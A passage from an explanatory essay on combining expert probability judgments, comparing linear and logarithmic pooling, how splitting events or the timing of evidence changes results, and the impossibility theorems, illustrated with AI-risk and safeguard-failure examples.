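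The difference matters when someone acts on the model. If a test shows that A holds, the averaged probability that B fails drops from 50 to 18 percent. If the company instead replaces A with a device that cannot fail, B's probability stays at 50 percent, because replacing A gives no evidence about which expert is right. An analyst who drew an arrow from A to B and read it as causal would wrongly conclude that the new device makes B less likely to fail.

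Bradley and colleagues argue that a group should not overrule an independence judgment that rests on a unanimous causal judgment. They propose settling the causal diagram before pooling any probabilities, since the probabilities alone don't show the experts' reasons. For example, one expert may think X causes Y through Z and another that Y causes X through Z, yet both will treat X and Y as independent once Z is known.

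Even when the experts agree about causes, the answer for the two safeguards depends on whether an expert who is right about A is more likely to be right about B. It is 41 percent if one expert is right about both, and 25 percent if being right about A is no guide to being right about B. Bradley and colleagues note that the aid agency would reasonably trust climatologists more on rainfall and political scientists more on conflict. In that case, a good forecast of drought is little evidence of skill at forecasting instability. When two safeguards are similar, being right about one is stronger evidence of being right about the other.

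## Why does a logarithmic pool's answer change when events are split or merged?

In the two-safeguard example, the logarithmic pool gave 25 percent with node pooling and 17 percent with output pooling. Even when the analyst pools everything in a single step, the result can change depending on which cases the analyst lists.

A pooling rule has marginalization consistency if pooling the experts' probabilities for detailed cases and then adding them up gives the same result as adding up each expert's probabilities first and then pooling. The linear pool has this property and, as McConway proved in 1981, is almost the only rule that does. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* notes that the linear pool's probability for an outcome depends only on the probabilities the experts gave to that outcome. In the logarithmic pool, the probability also depends on the other cases, because the last step divides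 each geometric mean by their sum. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, say that this rescaling makes the rule "holistic".

### Three lists of the same outcomes

The experts' probabilities that both safeguards fail are still 0.81 and 0.01. The shortest possible list has two cases, "both fail" and "not both". The geometric mean for "both fail" is √(0.81 × 0.01) = 0.09, and for "not both" it is √(0.19 × 0.99) = 0.434. These add up to 0.524, so the pooled probability of harm is 0.09/0.524, or 17.2 percent.

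An analyst who draws an event tree might start with safeguard A. If A holds, the harm can't occur, so that branch stops there. The tree has three endpoints, or leaves: both fail, only A fails, and A holds. Expert 1 gives them probabilities of 0.81, 0.09 and 0.10, and expert 2 gives them 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90. The geometric means are 0.09, 0.09 and 0.30, which add up to 0.48, so the pooled probability of harm is now 0.09/0.48, or 18.8 percent.

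With all four combinations of failures, every geometric mean is 0.09 and the probability of harm is 25 percent.

| Cases listed | Geometric means | Sum | Logarithmic pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fail; not both | 0.09, 0.434 | 0.524 | 17.2% | 41% |
| Both fail; only A fails; A holds | 0.09, 0.09, 0.30 | 0.48 | 18.8% | 41% |
| Both fail; only A fails; only B fails; neither fails | 0.09, 0.09, 0.09, 0.09 | 0.36 | 25% | 41% |

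The experts' beliefs and the geometric mean for "both fail" are the same in every row. Only the sum of the geometric means changes, and the logarithmic pool divides by that sum. The linear pool needs no rescaling, so it gives 41 percent every time.

The last row matches node pooling because both experts consider the safeguards independent. Each combination's probability is therefore a product, so pooling the combinations gives the same result as pooling each safeguard and multiplying. For independent nodes, node pooling is thus a logarithmic pool on the longest of these lists, and output pooling is a logarithmic pool on the shortest. The difference can be small, as in the earlier example from *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, where the probability that both events happen is 36.7 percent with four cases and 35.7 percent with two.

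Allard, Comunian and Renard (2012), in *Probability Aggregation Methods in Geoscience*, show that the geometric mean of the odds matches the logarithmic pool only when there are two possible outcomes. If the analyst pools the odds separately for each leaf of the event tree, the probabilities are 17.2, 9 and 50 percent, which add up to only 76 percent. Rescaling them to total 100 percent gives a 22.6 percent probability of harm, compared with 18.8 percent from the logarithmic pool.

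Ruling out cases does not cause this problem. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) explains that if the experts rule out some cases and rescale their other probabilities, the logarithmic pool keeps the same ratios between the remaining cases. For example, if everyone learns that at least one safeguard has failed, the three remaining combinations are still equally likely in the pool.

### Which way the answer moves

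Splitting a case changes the pool only if the experts disagree about how the case divides. Suppose the analyst splits one case into several kinds. Let sₖ be the share of the case that expert 1 assigns to kind k, and tₖ the share that expert 2 assigns to it. With equal weights, the split multiplies the case's total geometric mean by

overlap = √(s₁t₁) + √(s₂t₂) + …

The overlap is 1 if the experts agree on all the shares and less than 1 otherwise. Splitting the harm into kinds therefore lowers its pooled probability or leaves it unchanged, and splitting the harmless outcomes raises it or leaves it unchanged. If the analyst splits both, then

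new odds of harm = old odds × (overlap within the harm) / (overlap within the rest)

In the running example, the harm remains one event and "not both" is split into three. Expert 1 thinks that if the harm doesn't occur, exactly one safeguard has probably failed, while expert 2 thinks that neither has. The overlap between their judgments about these three events is 0.62, so the pooled odds of harm rise from 0.21 to 0.33, a probability of 25 percent.

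Splitting an event can change its pooled probability even when all the experts agree on that probability. Suppose two experts both give a catastrophe a 10 percent probability. One attributes 9 percentage points to misuse and 1 to an accident, and the other attributes 1 to misuse and 9 to an accident. If the analyst lists only "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the pooled probability of catastrophe is 10 percent. If the analyst lists the two kinds of catastrophe separately, their geometric means are 0.03 each and the mean for "no catastrophe" is 0.9. After normalization, the pooled probability of catastrophe is 0.06/0.96, or 6.3 percent, which is lower than either expert's estimate.

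Now suppose the analyst keeps "catastrophe" as one case but splits "no catastrophe" by whether regulation or better engineering prevented it. One expert gives these 81 and 9 percent, and the other gives the reverse. Both geometric means are 0.27, so the pooled probability of catastrophe rises to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.27 + 0.27), or 15.6 percent. If the analyst makes both splits, they reduce the weights of catastrophe and no catastrophe by the same factor, and the answer returns to 10 percent.

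### Adding a step or merging two routes

Modelers routinely make splits like these. When they add a sub-step to an attack model, they often divide the failures by where the attack stopped. Suppose an attack has four steps, and one expert gives each step a 0.9 probability of success while the other gives 0.5. If the only outcomes are "success" and "failure", the logarithmic pool gives a 26.3 percent probability of success. If failures are divided by the step at which the attack stopped, it gives 27.2 percent. The increase is small, but it occurs even though neither expert has changed their view of whether the attack would succeed.

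Merging two attack paths has the opposite effect from splitting a catastrophe into kinds. Suppose an attacker will use only one of two routes, and two experts agree that the attack has a 20 percent chance of success. One attributes 16 percentage points to a software flaw and 4 to a stolen password, and the other attributes 4 to the flaw and 16 to the password. The logarithmic pool gives a 16.7 percent chance of success if the two routes are listed separately and 20 percent if they are merged.

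Even the order in which a modeler draws an event tree can change the answer. Suppose the experts still disagree about safeguard A, giving it a 0.9 and a 0.1 probability of failure, but both give B a 0.5 probability. The pooled probability that both safeguards fail is 25 percent if the tree starts with A and 18.8 percent if it starts with B. In the second tree, the leaf "B holds" combines cases in which A fails with cases in which it holds, and the experts disagree about the proportions. In the first tree, the leaf "A holds" combines cases that differ only in whether B fails, and the experts agree on that probability. Since the failures are independent, there may be no engineering reason to prefer one tree to the other.

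This also lets people manipulate the result. Dietrich and List point out that if a group's probability for an event depends only on its members' probabilities for that event, nobody can change the group's probability of snow by adding hail to the agenda. The logarithmic pool doesn't have this protection, although adding hail would be harmless if every expert considered it independent of snow. Each expert would then divide both "snow" and "no snow" into hail and no hail in the same proportions, so the two overlaps would be equal and would cancel, even if the experts disagreed about hail. A developer who wanted a lower risk estimate could instead split the harm itself into kinds whose relative probabilities the experts dispute.

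### One expert's zero

If an expert with any positive weight gives a case a probability of zero, the logarithmic pool also gives it zero, even if that expert has only 1 percent of the weight. Allard and colleagues note that this is convenient in geology, where some sequences of rock layers can't occur. In a risk model, however, a zero may be a very small probability that an expert rounded down.

Whether an expert has a veto can also depend on the list of cases. Suppose two experts again give a catastrophe a 10 percent probability, but one attributes all of it to misuse and the other all of it to an accident. If the analyst lists misuse and accident separately, each has a zero from one expert, so the logarithmic pool gives catastrophe a probability of zero. If the analyst merges them, the logarithmic pool gives 10 percent. The linear pool gives 10 percent either way. *Expert Elicitation and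 Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* calls the linear pool more conservative because it keeps every value that any expert considers plausible.

If every case gets a zero from at least one expert, all the geometric means are zero and the analyst can't rescale them. Dietrich and List explain that the usual definition excludes zeros for this reason. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, impose a similar condition on continuous distributions. Allard and colleagues suggest limiting probabilities to a range such as 0.001 to 0.999, but the choice of limit then has a large effect on the result. If one expert gives a harm 81 percent and the other gives it zero, replacing the zero with 0.001 gives a pooled probability of 6.1 percent, compared with 0.2 percent if the replacement is one in a million.

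This sensitivity to small probabilities is useful when experts have good reasons for them. Suppose an accident has three possible causes, and two experts have each almost ruled out a different one. Each gives that cause a probability of 0.001 and splits the rest equally between the other two. The logarithmic pool gives the cause neither expert doubts a probability of 92 percent. The linear pool gives it 50 percent, as each expert does, so it doesn't combine what they have learned.

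### Is there a right list of cases?

In *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, Pettigrew (2017) treats the logarithmic pool's dependence on how events are listed as a reason to prefer the linear pool. In his example, two epidemiologists estimate when the next flu pandemic will occur. One gives 20 percent to 2019, 30 percent to 2020 and 50 percent to neither year. The other gives 60, 30 and 10 percent. The linear pool gives a 70 percent probability of a pandemic in one of the two years, whether the analyst pools the years separately or together. The logarithmic pool gives 74.3 percent when the analyst lists all three cases, and would give 75 percent if the analyst listed only "either year" and "neither".

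Pettigrew also considers a method that treats "2019 or 2020" as a fourth statement. It finds the consistent set of probabilities closest on average to the experts' answers to all four, using the measure of distance that matches the logarithmic pool. This gives about 73 percent. He argues that someone who favors the logarithmic pool must choose between this method and the three-case calculation, and that the linear pool avoids this choice.

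A defender of the logarithmic pool can reply that the analyst should always use the finest list of cases that the experts agree on. The correct logarithmic pool for the two safeguards would then be 25 percent, and the 17.2 percent would be an error caused by discarding detail. There is some mathematical support for this, because once a list separates cases with different ratios between the experts' probabilities, splitting them further in proportions that the experts agree on doesn't change the answer. Expert 1's probability is 81 times expert 2's for both safeguards failing, equal to it for exactly one failing, and 1/81 of it for neither failing. A list of these three cases therefore also gives 25 percent. The event tree has three cases too, but it gives 18.8 percent because "A holds" combines two different ratios.

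*No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* notes that the logarithmic pool can be interpreted as averaging the experts' evidence, which links it to a question about Bayesian updating. *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox*, a forum post, observes that merging outcomes can change the result of an update, and asks what the right level of detail is. A commenter replies that there is no real paradox, because the probability of the evidence given "B or C" depends on the relative probabilities of B and C. Someone who merges them without keeping track of those probabilities lacks the information to update correctly. On this view, the analyst should keep the cases separate until after pooling and then add them up.

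But the finest agreed list depends on which questions the experts answered. If the analyst had also asked what kind of harm would follow when both safeguards failed, and the experts had disagreed, the 25 percent would have fallen. So two teams could consult the same experts, each use the finest list available to them, and still report different risks. The experts may also not have considered the same questions. Pettigrew (2022) finds far fewer proposals for pooling opinions on different sets of propositions than on a shared set, and argues that the existing proposals for different sets have undesirable features.

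Another option is to decide which events are fundamental. Dietrich and List (2013) distinguish "basic" events from "derivative" ones, and propose pooling the basic events first and letting the results constrain the derivative ones. A modeler might treat the failure of each safeguard as basic and the harm as derivative. This gives a reason to choose one list of events over another, but not necessarily to use the logarithmic pool. Under a variety of assumptions, their approach leads back to linear pooling for the basic events.

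Some researchers question whether marginalization consistency is desirable. Dietrich and List doubt that the group's probability for "snow or wind" should depend only on what its members think of that combination, rather than on their views of snow and wind separately. Kyburg and Pittarelli object that the property wastes information. In their example, someone asks two professors several questions about Nixon, including whether he is an extraterrestrial. A professor who gives this any positive probability is not worth listening to on the other questions either, but a linear pool with fixed weights gives the same probabilities for those questions whether or not the extraterrestrial question is asked. The example is a good reason to use the detailed answers when choosing the experts' weights, but a weaker reason to want the logarithmic pool's kind of dependence on them, which lowers the probability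 of a catastrophe when two equally credible experts disagree about its cause.

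## Does it matter whether experts are pooled before or after new evidence arrives?

Experts usually give their estimates before all the evidence is available. When a new test result or incident arrives, the analyst can update the pooled probability, or ask each expert to update and then pool again. A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if both methods give the same answer whenever the experts agree on how likely the evidence is under each possible case. Albert Madansky proposed this property in 1964 in RAND's *Externally Bayesian Groups* as an axiom of group rationality, under which the group's decisions should look to an outsider like those of a single Bayesian.

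Suppose two experts estimate the probability that a new AI model can break into a well-defended company network. Expert 1 gives 50 percent and expert 2 gives 10 percent. The model then succeeds on a related test, and both agree that success is nine times as likely if the model has the ability as if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, each multiplies their odds by nine. Expert 1's odds go from 1 to 9, and expert 2's go from 1/9 to 1.

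| | Before the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 50% | 90% |
| Expert 2 | 10% | 50% |
| Linear pool, averaging first and then updating | 30% | 79.4% |
| Linear pool, updating first and then averaging | 30% | 70% |
| Logarithmic pool, either order | 25% | 75% |

The logarithmic pool gives 75 percent either way because its weights add up to one. Let L(j) be the probability of the evidence if case j is true. Apart from rescaling, pooling the updated opinions gives

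[p₁(j)L(j)]^w₁ × … × [pₙ(j)L(j)]^wₙ = p₁(j)^w₁ × … × pₙ(j)^wₙ × L(j)^(w₁ + … + wₙ)

When the weights add up to one, the last factor is just L(j), so the right side is the pooled prior updated once.

In *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, Genest proved that under certain regularity conditions the logarithmic pool is the only rule of its kind with this property, but it lacks marginalization consistency. Dietrich and List point out that other rules also qualify if the weights can vary with the experts' opinions, and they consider the conditions that exclude those rules technical and not especially compelling.

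Without this property, someone who controls the evidence can influence the group's answer by choosing when to release it. A developer who wanted a low risk estimate from a linear pool would publish the test result before the experts' estimates were averaged, and get 70 percent instead of 79.4. Faria and Smith (1997), in *Conditionally externally Bayesian pooling operators in chain graphs*, cite Howard Raiffa's similar worry that people might try to gain influence by insisting that the group count their opinions before an experiment's outcome is known. They also repeat Genest's point that an externally Bayesian group needn't meet again after the data come in. That would save a lot of work in AI risk modeling, where experts are hard to recruit even once.

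### Why the linear pool gives two answers

When an analyst updates a linear pool, the experts' weights change. Let mᵢ be the probability that expert i gave to the evidence before anyone saw it, and qᵢ the expert's probability for the hypothesis afterwards. The expert's probability that the hypothesis is true and the evidence occurs is mᵢqᵢ. Averaging these products and dividing by the average probability of the evidence gives

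updated pool = Σ vᵢqᵢ, where vᵢ = wᵢmᵢ / (w₁m₁ + … + wₙmₙ)

The result is still an average of the updated opinions, but experts who thought the evidence more likely now have more weight.

In the example, suppose the model succeeds on the test with probability 0.9 if it has the ability and 0.1 if it doesn't. Expert 1 expected success with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and expert 2 with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. After a success, their weights become 0.5/0.68 = 0.735 and 0.18/0.68 = 0.265. Their updated probabilities that the model has the ability are 0.9 and 0.5, so the updated pool is 0.735 × 0.9 + 0.265 × 0.5 = 0.794. Averaging with the old, equal weights gives 0.70.

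The gap is again a covariance, now between the experts' probabilities for the evidence and their updated opinions, divided by the average probability of the evidence. Here that is 0.032/0.34, or 9.4 percentage points. The gap is zero if all the experts found the evidence equally likely. For a yes-or-no hypothesis with an agreed likelihood, averaging first always moves the answer further in the direction of the evidence than updating first does. If the model had failed the test, the pooled probability would have fallen to 4.5 percent with averaging first and 5.6 percent with updating first.

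A group that keeps its old weights can be made to lose money whatever the test result. Suppose it bets using the probabilities from its linear pool. Before the test, an opponent sells it a ticket for $79.41 that pays $100 if the model has the ability, with a refund if the model fails the test, and another for $3.40 that pays $10 if the model succeeds. Both prices are fair at the pooled probabilities. If the model fails, the group loses $3.40. If it succeeds, the group gains $6.60 on the second ticket, but it now values the first at only $70 and sells it back at a loss of $9.41, for a net loss of $2.81. Russell and colleagues use an argument of this type to conclude that groups should update by Bayes' rule.

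Dietrich, in *A theory of Bayesian groups*, calls the failure to do so a "death penalty for the averaging rule". But the rule he rejects has fixed weights. If the analyst changes the weights by the formula above, both orders give 79.4 percent, so the opponent has nothing to exploit. Koliander and colleagues describe the same procedure as Bayesian model averaging, in which statisticians weight each model's answer by the probability that the model is correct, given the data. The procedure falls outside Dietrich's theory because he assumes that the group's beliefs depend only on its members' current beliefs. With changing weights, they also depend on the members' earlier predictions.

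### Evidence that only one expert has

External Bayesianity concerns evidence that everyone receives. If only expert 2 hears about the successful test, expert 2 moves from 10 to 50 percent, expert 1 stays at 50, and the logarithmic pool is 50 percent. If expert 2 had told the group, the pool would have been 75 percent. Because expert 2 has a weight of one half, the evidence multiplies the pooled odds by only three when it should multiply them by nine.

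Dietrich and List propose a different requirement for such cases, which they call individualwise Bayesianity. It should make no difference whether one expert learns something privately before pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. They prove that only multiplicative pools meet this requirement:

p(j) = c × p₀(j) × p₁(j) × … × pₙ(j)

Each expert's probability has an exponent of one, so everyone's evidence counts in full. The extra distribution p₀ is fixed in advance and can correct for what the experts knew in common. Suppose two experts both start at 50 percent, learn different things and arrive at 90 percent. Each expert's evidence multiplies the odds by nine, so together they should reach odds of 81 to 1, or 98.8 percent. A uniform p₀ gives this answer. If they had both started at 10 percent and still arrived at 90 percent, their evidence would have been stronger and the correct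 answer would be 99.9 percent. A uniform p₀ would still give 98.8 percent, because it counts their shared starting point twice.

Multiplicative pooling gives badly wrong results when experts share evidence. If ten experts read the same reports and each gives a catastrophe a 10 percent probability, multiplicative pooling with a uniform p₀ gives about one in 3.5 billion. In the original example, where both experts see the test result, multiplying first and then updating gives 50 percent, while updating first and then multiplying, which counts the test twice, gives 90 percent.

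So the right exponents depend on how much the experts' evidence overlaps. Razo and Cohen (2026), in *Dual Boundary Condition Inference*, find the same division when they combine two distributions with equal exponents. An update common to both requires exponents of one half, while an update to only one requires exponents of one. *Composite Bayesian inference* describes weights that add up to one as cautious, since using them assumes the sources are completely redundant, and weights of one each as possibly overconfident. An analyst could choose exponents in between, such as 0.75 each, which would give 96.4 percent for the two experts who moved from 50 to 90 percent.

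Experts on AI risk have access to the same published benchmark results but may have private knowledge of attacks on their own companies. If they discuss their reasons before giving final answers, as the experts in the ransomware exercise did, more of the evidence becomes shared, and weights that add up to one become easier to defend. But discussion seldom makes all the evidence shared, and Dietrich proves that no rule can handle both shared and private evidence correctly if the evidence comes from outside the set of events that the group assigns probabilities to.

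### When the experts disagree about what the evidence means

So far, the experts have agreed that the test result was nine times as likely if the model had the ability as if it didn't. Experts on AI often disagree about how strong such evidence is, for example because some think a benchmark measures a real skill and others don't. External Bayesianity does not apply in that case, because there is no common likelihood with which to update the pool.

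Suppose two experts both give the model a 10 percent probability of having the ability and think a model without it would succeed on the test 1 percent of the time. Expert 1 thinks a model with the ability would succeed 90 percent of the time, but Expert 2 thinks the test is so badly designed that even a capable model would succeed only 10 percent of the time. The model then takes the test and succeeds.

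| Method | Probability that the model has the ability |
|---|---|
| Expert 1 alone | 90.9% |
| Expert 2 alone | 52.6% |
| Update each expert, then linear pool with equal weights | 71.8% |
| Update each expert, then logarithmic pool | 76.9% |
| Logarithmic pool at each node, then update | 84.7% |
| Linear pool of the joint distributions, then update | 84.7% |

The two logarithmic answers differ because of the rescaling. One expert thinks the result is 90 times as likely if the model has the ability as if it doesn't, and the other thinks it is 10 times as likely. The geometric mean of these ratios is 30. Koliander and colleagues show that logarithmic pooling after separate updates always gives the same answer as updating the pooled prior once with a combined likelihood of this kind, which doesn't depend on the experts' priors. Here that update raises the odds from 1/9 to 30/9, a probability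 of 76.9 percent. In node pooling, the analyst first pools 0.9 and 0.1 into one probability for the test node. Their geometric mean is 0.3, but rescaling raises it to 0.5, so the result is 50 times as likely if the model has the ability.

Pooling the experts' joint distributions of ability and test result with the logarithmic rule also gives a 76.9 percent probability of the ability after the update. Before the test, however, the pooled probability is only 6.3 percent, although both experts say 10 percent. It is lower for the same reason that splitting a catastrophe into disputed kinds lowered its probability.

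With Faria and Smith's method, the group can pool node by node and still update consistently, but the experts have to give up their own readings of the evidence. The group starts at the end of the network, pools the experts' opinions there, and uses the pooled likelihood to update each expert's opinion about the node before. In the example, both experts would accept that the result is 50 times as likely if the model has the ability as if it doesn't. Updating and then pooling would give 84.7 percent, the same as pooling and then updating. Faria and Smith acknowledge that the method is externally Bayesian only in a sequential sense, and that strict external Bayesianity holds only when the graph has no links.

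### Evidence that settles a node

An incident sometimes settles the state of a node in a risk model, as when safeguard A fails in the two-safeguard example. Dietrich shows that for such evidence, the logarithmic pool of the joint distributions gives the same answer whether the experts are pooled before or after updating. This holds for any positive weights, even if they don't add up to one and only one expert saw the incident. In the example, safeguard B's failure probability is 50 percent either way. With the linear pool, updating the average gives the 82 percent found earlier, while averaging the experts' updated answers with equal weights gives 50 percent. Changing those weights to 0.9 and 0.1 gives 82 percent again.

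An analyst who has kept only the pooled outputs can't update them. The logarithmic pool of the experts' outputs, which covered only the cases "both fail" and "not both," gave "both fail" a probability of 17.2 percent. To update that number after A fails, the analyst needs the probability that A would fail in the "not both" case. Expert 1's answers imply 47 percent and expert 2's imply 9 percent, so the experts disagree on the likelihood even though they agree that A failed. The analyst has to return to each expert's full set of answers, enter the incident and run the model again.

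The analyst needs more care when evidence only shifts a node's probability, as when an inspection suggests that A has failed without proving it. *Jeffrey conditioning and external Bayesianity* (Wagner, 2010) shows that externally Bayesian rules also commute with such updates if the analyst describes the evidence by how much it multiplies the odds. They may not commute if the analyst describes it by the resulting probability. Suppose the inspection leads everyone to put A's failure at 80 percent in the three-leaf event tree from earlier. Pooling first and then setting A's failure to 80 percent gives 80 percent, but if each expert makes the change before pooling, the logarithmic pool gives 70.6 percent.

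*Site‐Specific Updating and Aggregation of Bayesian Belief Network Models for Multiple Experts* (Stiber, Small and Pantazidou, 2004) shows how an analyst can update a set of complete networks. Networks from 21 experts each predicted whether trichloroethene, a toxic solvent, was breaking down in a site's polluted groundwater through a reaction that removes its chlorine. If it was, monitoring the site and letting natural processes clean it up might be feasible. The networks included 14 measurable conditions that were either causes or effects of the reaction.

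The method uses Bayes' rule twice, first to update each expert's network with the site measurements, and then to weight the networks by the probability each had assigned to those measurements. The second step is easy to compute. The analyst enters the observations one at a time, notes the probability the network gave each one just before it was entered, and multiplies these probabilities together. Stiber and colleagues tried the method on hypothetical and real site data and found that its predictions could differ significantly from a simple average. The choice of weights can therefore affect a decision about a site, although the difference alone doesn't show that the method's predictions are more accurate.

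### Should experts lose weight when they are surprised?

Reweighting gives more weight to experts who predict well, which is hard to object to in principle. Faria and Smith quote Dennis Lindley's complaint that it seems "perverse" to fix the weights in advance and ignore later evidence about who the better forecasters are. The complaint applies to the logarithmic pool too. In the first example, expert 1 thought the test result 2.8 times as likely as expert 2 did, but the pool stays at 75 percent only if their weights remain equal. With the new weights of 0.735 and 0.265, the pool would give 83 percent and would no longer be externally Bayesian.

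However, an expert can lose almost all their weight after a single surprise. The optimist who gave each safeguard a 0.1 percent probability of failure kept only 1 percent of the weight once A had failed. Such an expert may deserve this, or may have been careless about one small number but sensible about everything else. Someone who answered zero would lose all their weight, and no later evidence could restore it.

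Many small differences can have the same effect. If one of 21 equally weighted experts gave each of 14 observations twice the probability that the others did, that expert would get 99.9 percent of the weight. This would be reasonable if one of the networks were exactly right and the analyst only had to find out which. If all of them are rough approximations, the weight goes to whichever happens to fit best, and the other 20 experts have almost no influence. An analyst can soften the effect by raising each expert's fit to a power below one. With a power of one half, the leading expert would get 86 percent, but the updates would no longer follow Bayes' rule exactly.

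Another problem is that reweighting changes an expert's weight at every node together. Someone who predicts AI test results well would gain influence over the estimates of how many criminal groups will attack and how much damage they will do, even though the expert may know very little about either. Faria and Smith's method lets the weights differ between nodes, so an analyst could raise this expert's weight for AI capabilities without changing the weights for crime.

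## What do the impossibility theorems prove?

The linear pool can make independent events dependent, and its answer can change depending on whether the judgments are pooled before or after an update. The logarithmic pool's answer depends on how the analyst divides the possibilities into cases. In the 1980s, statisticians and philosophers proved that no formula solves all these problems unless it ignores all the experts or all but one. For each theorem, they chose some requirements for a pooling rule and worked out which rules meet them. The impossibility results apply only when there are at least three possible cases, and one requires at least five, so none applies to a single yes-or-no event.

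### Why marginalization consistency requires the linear pool

Dietrich and List credit the central theorem to Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981). It applies when there are at least three mutually exclusive cases and the experts may give them any probabilities that add up to one. Under those conditions, the linear pool is the only rule with both marginalization consistency and zero preservation. Zero preservation means that a case gets zero probability from the pool if every expert gives it zero. McConway showed that marginalization consistency is equivalent to requiring that the pooled probability of an event depend only on the experts' probabilities for that event.

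The proof is short. Call the cases A, B and C, and let x be the list of the experts' probabilities for A and y the list for B. The list for C is then 1 − x − y. The pooled probability of each case depends only on its own list, and the three must add up to one:

D_A(x) + D_B(y) + D_C(1 − x − y) = 1

If every expert gives B zero, this becomes D_A(x) + D_C(1 − x) = 1. If every expert gives A zero, it becomes D_B(y) + D_C(1 − y) = 1. So A and B must have the same function, D, and D_C(1 − x − y) equals 1 − D(x + y). Substituting this into the first equation gives

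D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y)

A function that is additive in this way and stays between 0 and 1 must be a weighted sum of the experts' probabilities. The weights can't be negative, and they sum to 1 because a case that every expert considers certain must be certain in the pool. If there are more than three cases, the same argument applies to any three of them when every expert gives the others a probability of 0.

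With only two cases, there is no third case to vary, and the argument fails. Lehrer and Wagner note that a wide variety of nonlinear rules then meet the requirements. The logarithmic pool is one of them, which is why its problems with splitting and merging appear only when there are more cases than "harm" and "no harm".

Without zero preservation, the pool can also include an opinion that doesn't come from the experts. Koliander and colleagues prove that, for continuous quantities, if marginalization consistency is the only requirement, the pool can be a weighted average of the experts' distributions and one distribution fixed in advance, which could be the analyst's own view.

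The theorem also rules out giving experts more weight on their own subjects. Suppose an accident has three possible causes. An electrician assigns 80 percent probability to a wiring fault, and a hydraulics engineer assigns 70 percent to a burst pipe. An analyst who trusts each expert completely on their own subject gets probabilities that add to at least 150 percent. Dietrich and List point out that varying the weights between events can produce this kind of contradiction. Node pooling can use different weights at different nodes without breaking the rules of probability, but it does not satisfy marginalization consistency.

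These results assume that the group needs a probability for every combination of cases. In *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, Dietrich and List show that the same requirements allow some nonlinear rules when the group considers a more limited set of events. For example, an analyst who wanted only separate probabilities for ten unrelated yes-or-no nodes could use the logarithmic pool for each. But a risk model's output is a combination of its nodes, so a modeler who also wants the output to be consistent can't use this exception.

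### Adding a second requirement leaves a dictator

Lehrer and Wagner added independence preservation to the list in 1983. They proved that with at least three cases, only a dictatorship has marginalization consistency, zero preservation and independence preservation. The first two properties already require a linear pool, so it is enough to check which linear pools preserve independence.

Suppose two experts have weights w and 1 − w. They give event A probabilities p₁ and p₂ and event B probabilities q₁ and q₂, and both consider the events independent. The pooled probability that both events happen, minus the product of their pooled probabilities, is

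wp₁q₁ + (1 − w)p₂q₂ − [wp₁ + (1 − w)p₂][wq₁ + (1 − w)q₂] = w(1 − w)(p₁ − p₂)(q₁ − q₂)

The pool keeps the events independent only if this is zero. Since the experts may disagree about both events, it is guaranteed to be zero only if w is 0 or 1. The same formula applies to a larger group when one expert has weight w and all the others agree with each other, because the others then count as a single expert with weight 1 − w. Each expert's weight must therefore be 0 or 1, and since the weights add up to 1, one expert has all the weight.

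With exactly three cases, the proof relies on an odd kind of independence, in which two events are independent because one of them is certain. In Lehrer and Wagner's example, one expert gives the cases probabilities of 0, 1/2 and 1/2, and everyone else gives 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The events are "case 1 or 2" and "case 2 or 3". The first expert gives the second event probability 1, and the others give the first event probability 1. An event with probability 1 is independent of every other event. Lehrer and Wagner acknowledge that some readers may find this unusual, and show that with four cases an ordinary example also works.

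Also in the 1980s, Genest found that external Bayesianity conflicts with marginalization consistency in the same way. In *A Conflict Between Two Axioms for Combining Subjective Distributions* (1984), he showed that a rule with both properties ignores every opinion but one. The proof for a linear pool again comes down to w(1 − w). Suppose two experts give a hypothesis probabilities a and b, and agree that some new evidence is λ times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Let

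m₁ = λa + 1 − a and m₂ = λb + 1 − b

These are proportional to the probabilities that the experts gave to the evidence before they saw it. Their updated opinions are λa/m₁ and λb/m₂, which differ by λ(a − b)/(m₁m₂). The earlier covariance formula then gives the gap between updating the pool and pooling the updates as

w(1 − w)λ(λ − 1)(a − b)² / (m₁m₂m), where m = wm₁ + (1 − w)m₂

If the experts disagree and the evidence is informative, every factor except w(1 − w) is nonzero, so w must be 0 or 1 here too. The conflict arises only with three or more cases, because with two the logarithmic pool has both properties.

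Koliander and colleagues show that for continuous quantities, both results hold without zero preservation as a separate requirement. For a finite list of cases there is one more exception, a rule that always assigns probability 1 to the same case. This rule meets every requirement except zero preservation and unanimity, but it is useless because it ignores all the experts.

They also replace external Bayesianity with the property that lets a logarithmic pool incorporate different likelihoods from different experts in a single update. The only rules that satisfy both this property and marginalization consistency are dictatorships and rules that return a fixed distribution whatever the experts say.

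### What external Bayesianity allows by itself

An analyst who gives up marginalization consistency has more choice. Koliander and colleagues give exact conditions for Genest's theorem that only the logarithmic pool is externally Bayesian. For continuous quantities, the theorem holds if the pooled density at each point, before rescaling, is a function of only the experts' densities at that point, and the function is the same at every point. If the function may differ between points, the analyst can also multiply the pool by a fixed factor at each point, for example to give more weight to severe outcomes. The pool is still externally Bayesian, but it may then differ from an opinion that all the experts share.

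In *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (1986), Genest, McConway and Schervish dropped these conditions and described every rule with the property. As Dietrich and List explain, weights that vary with the experts' opinions qualify only if an update on shared evidence never changes them. For a yes-or-no event, shared evidence multiplies every expert's odds by the same number, so the ratio between two experts' odds stays the same. An analyst could therefore give two-thirds of the weight to the lower estimate whenever the odds differ by more than a factor of five. In the earlier example of the AI model's test, the experts' odds differ by a factor of nine both before and after the result. This rule gives 18.8 percent before the test. After the test it gives 67.5 percent, whether the analyst pools or updates first.

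The median is also externally Bayesian for a yes-or-no event with an odd number of experts. Shared evidence doesn't change the order of the experts' probabilities, so the same expert stays in the middle. With three or more possible outcomes, the medians may not add up to one.

### Why the fifth case matters

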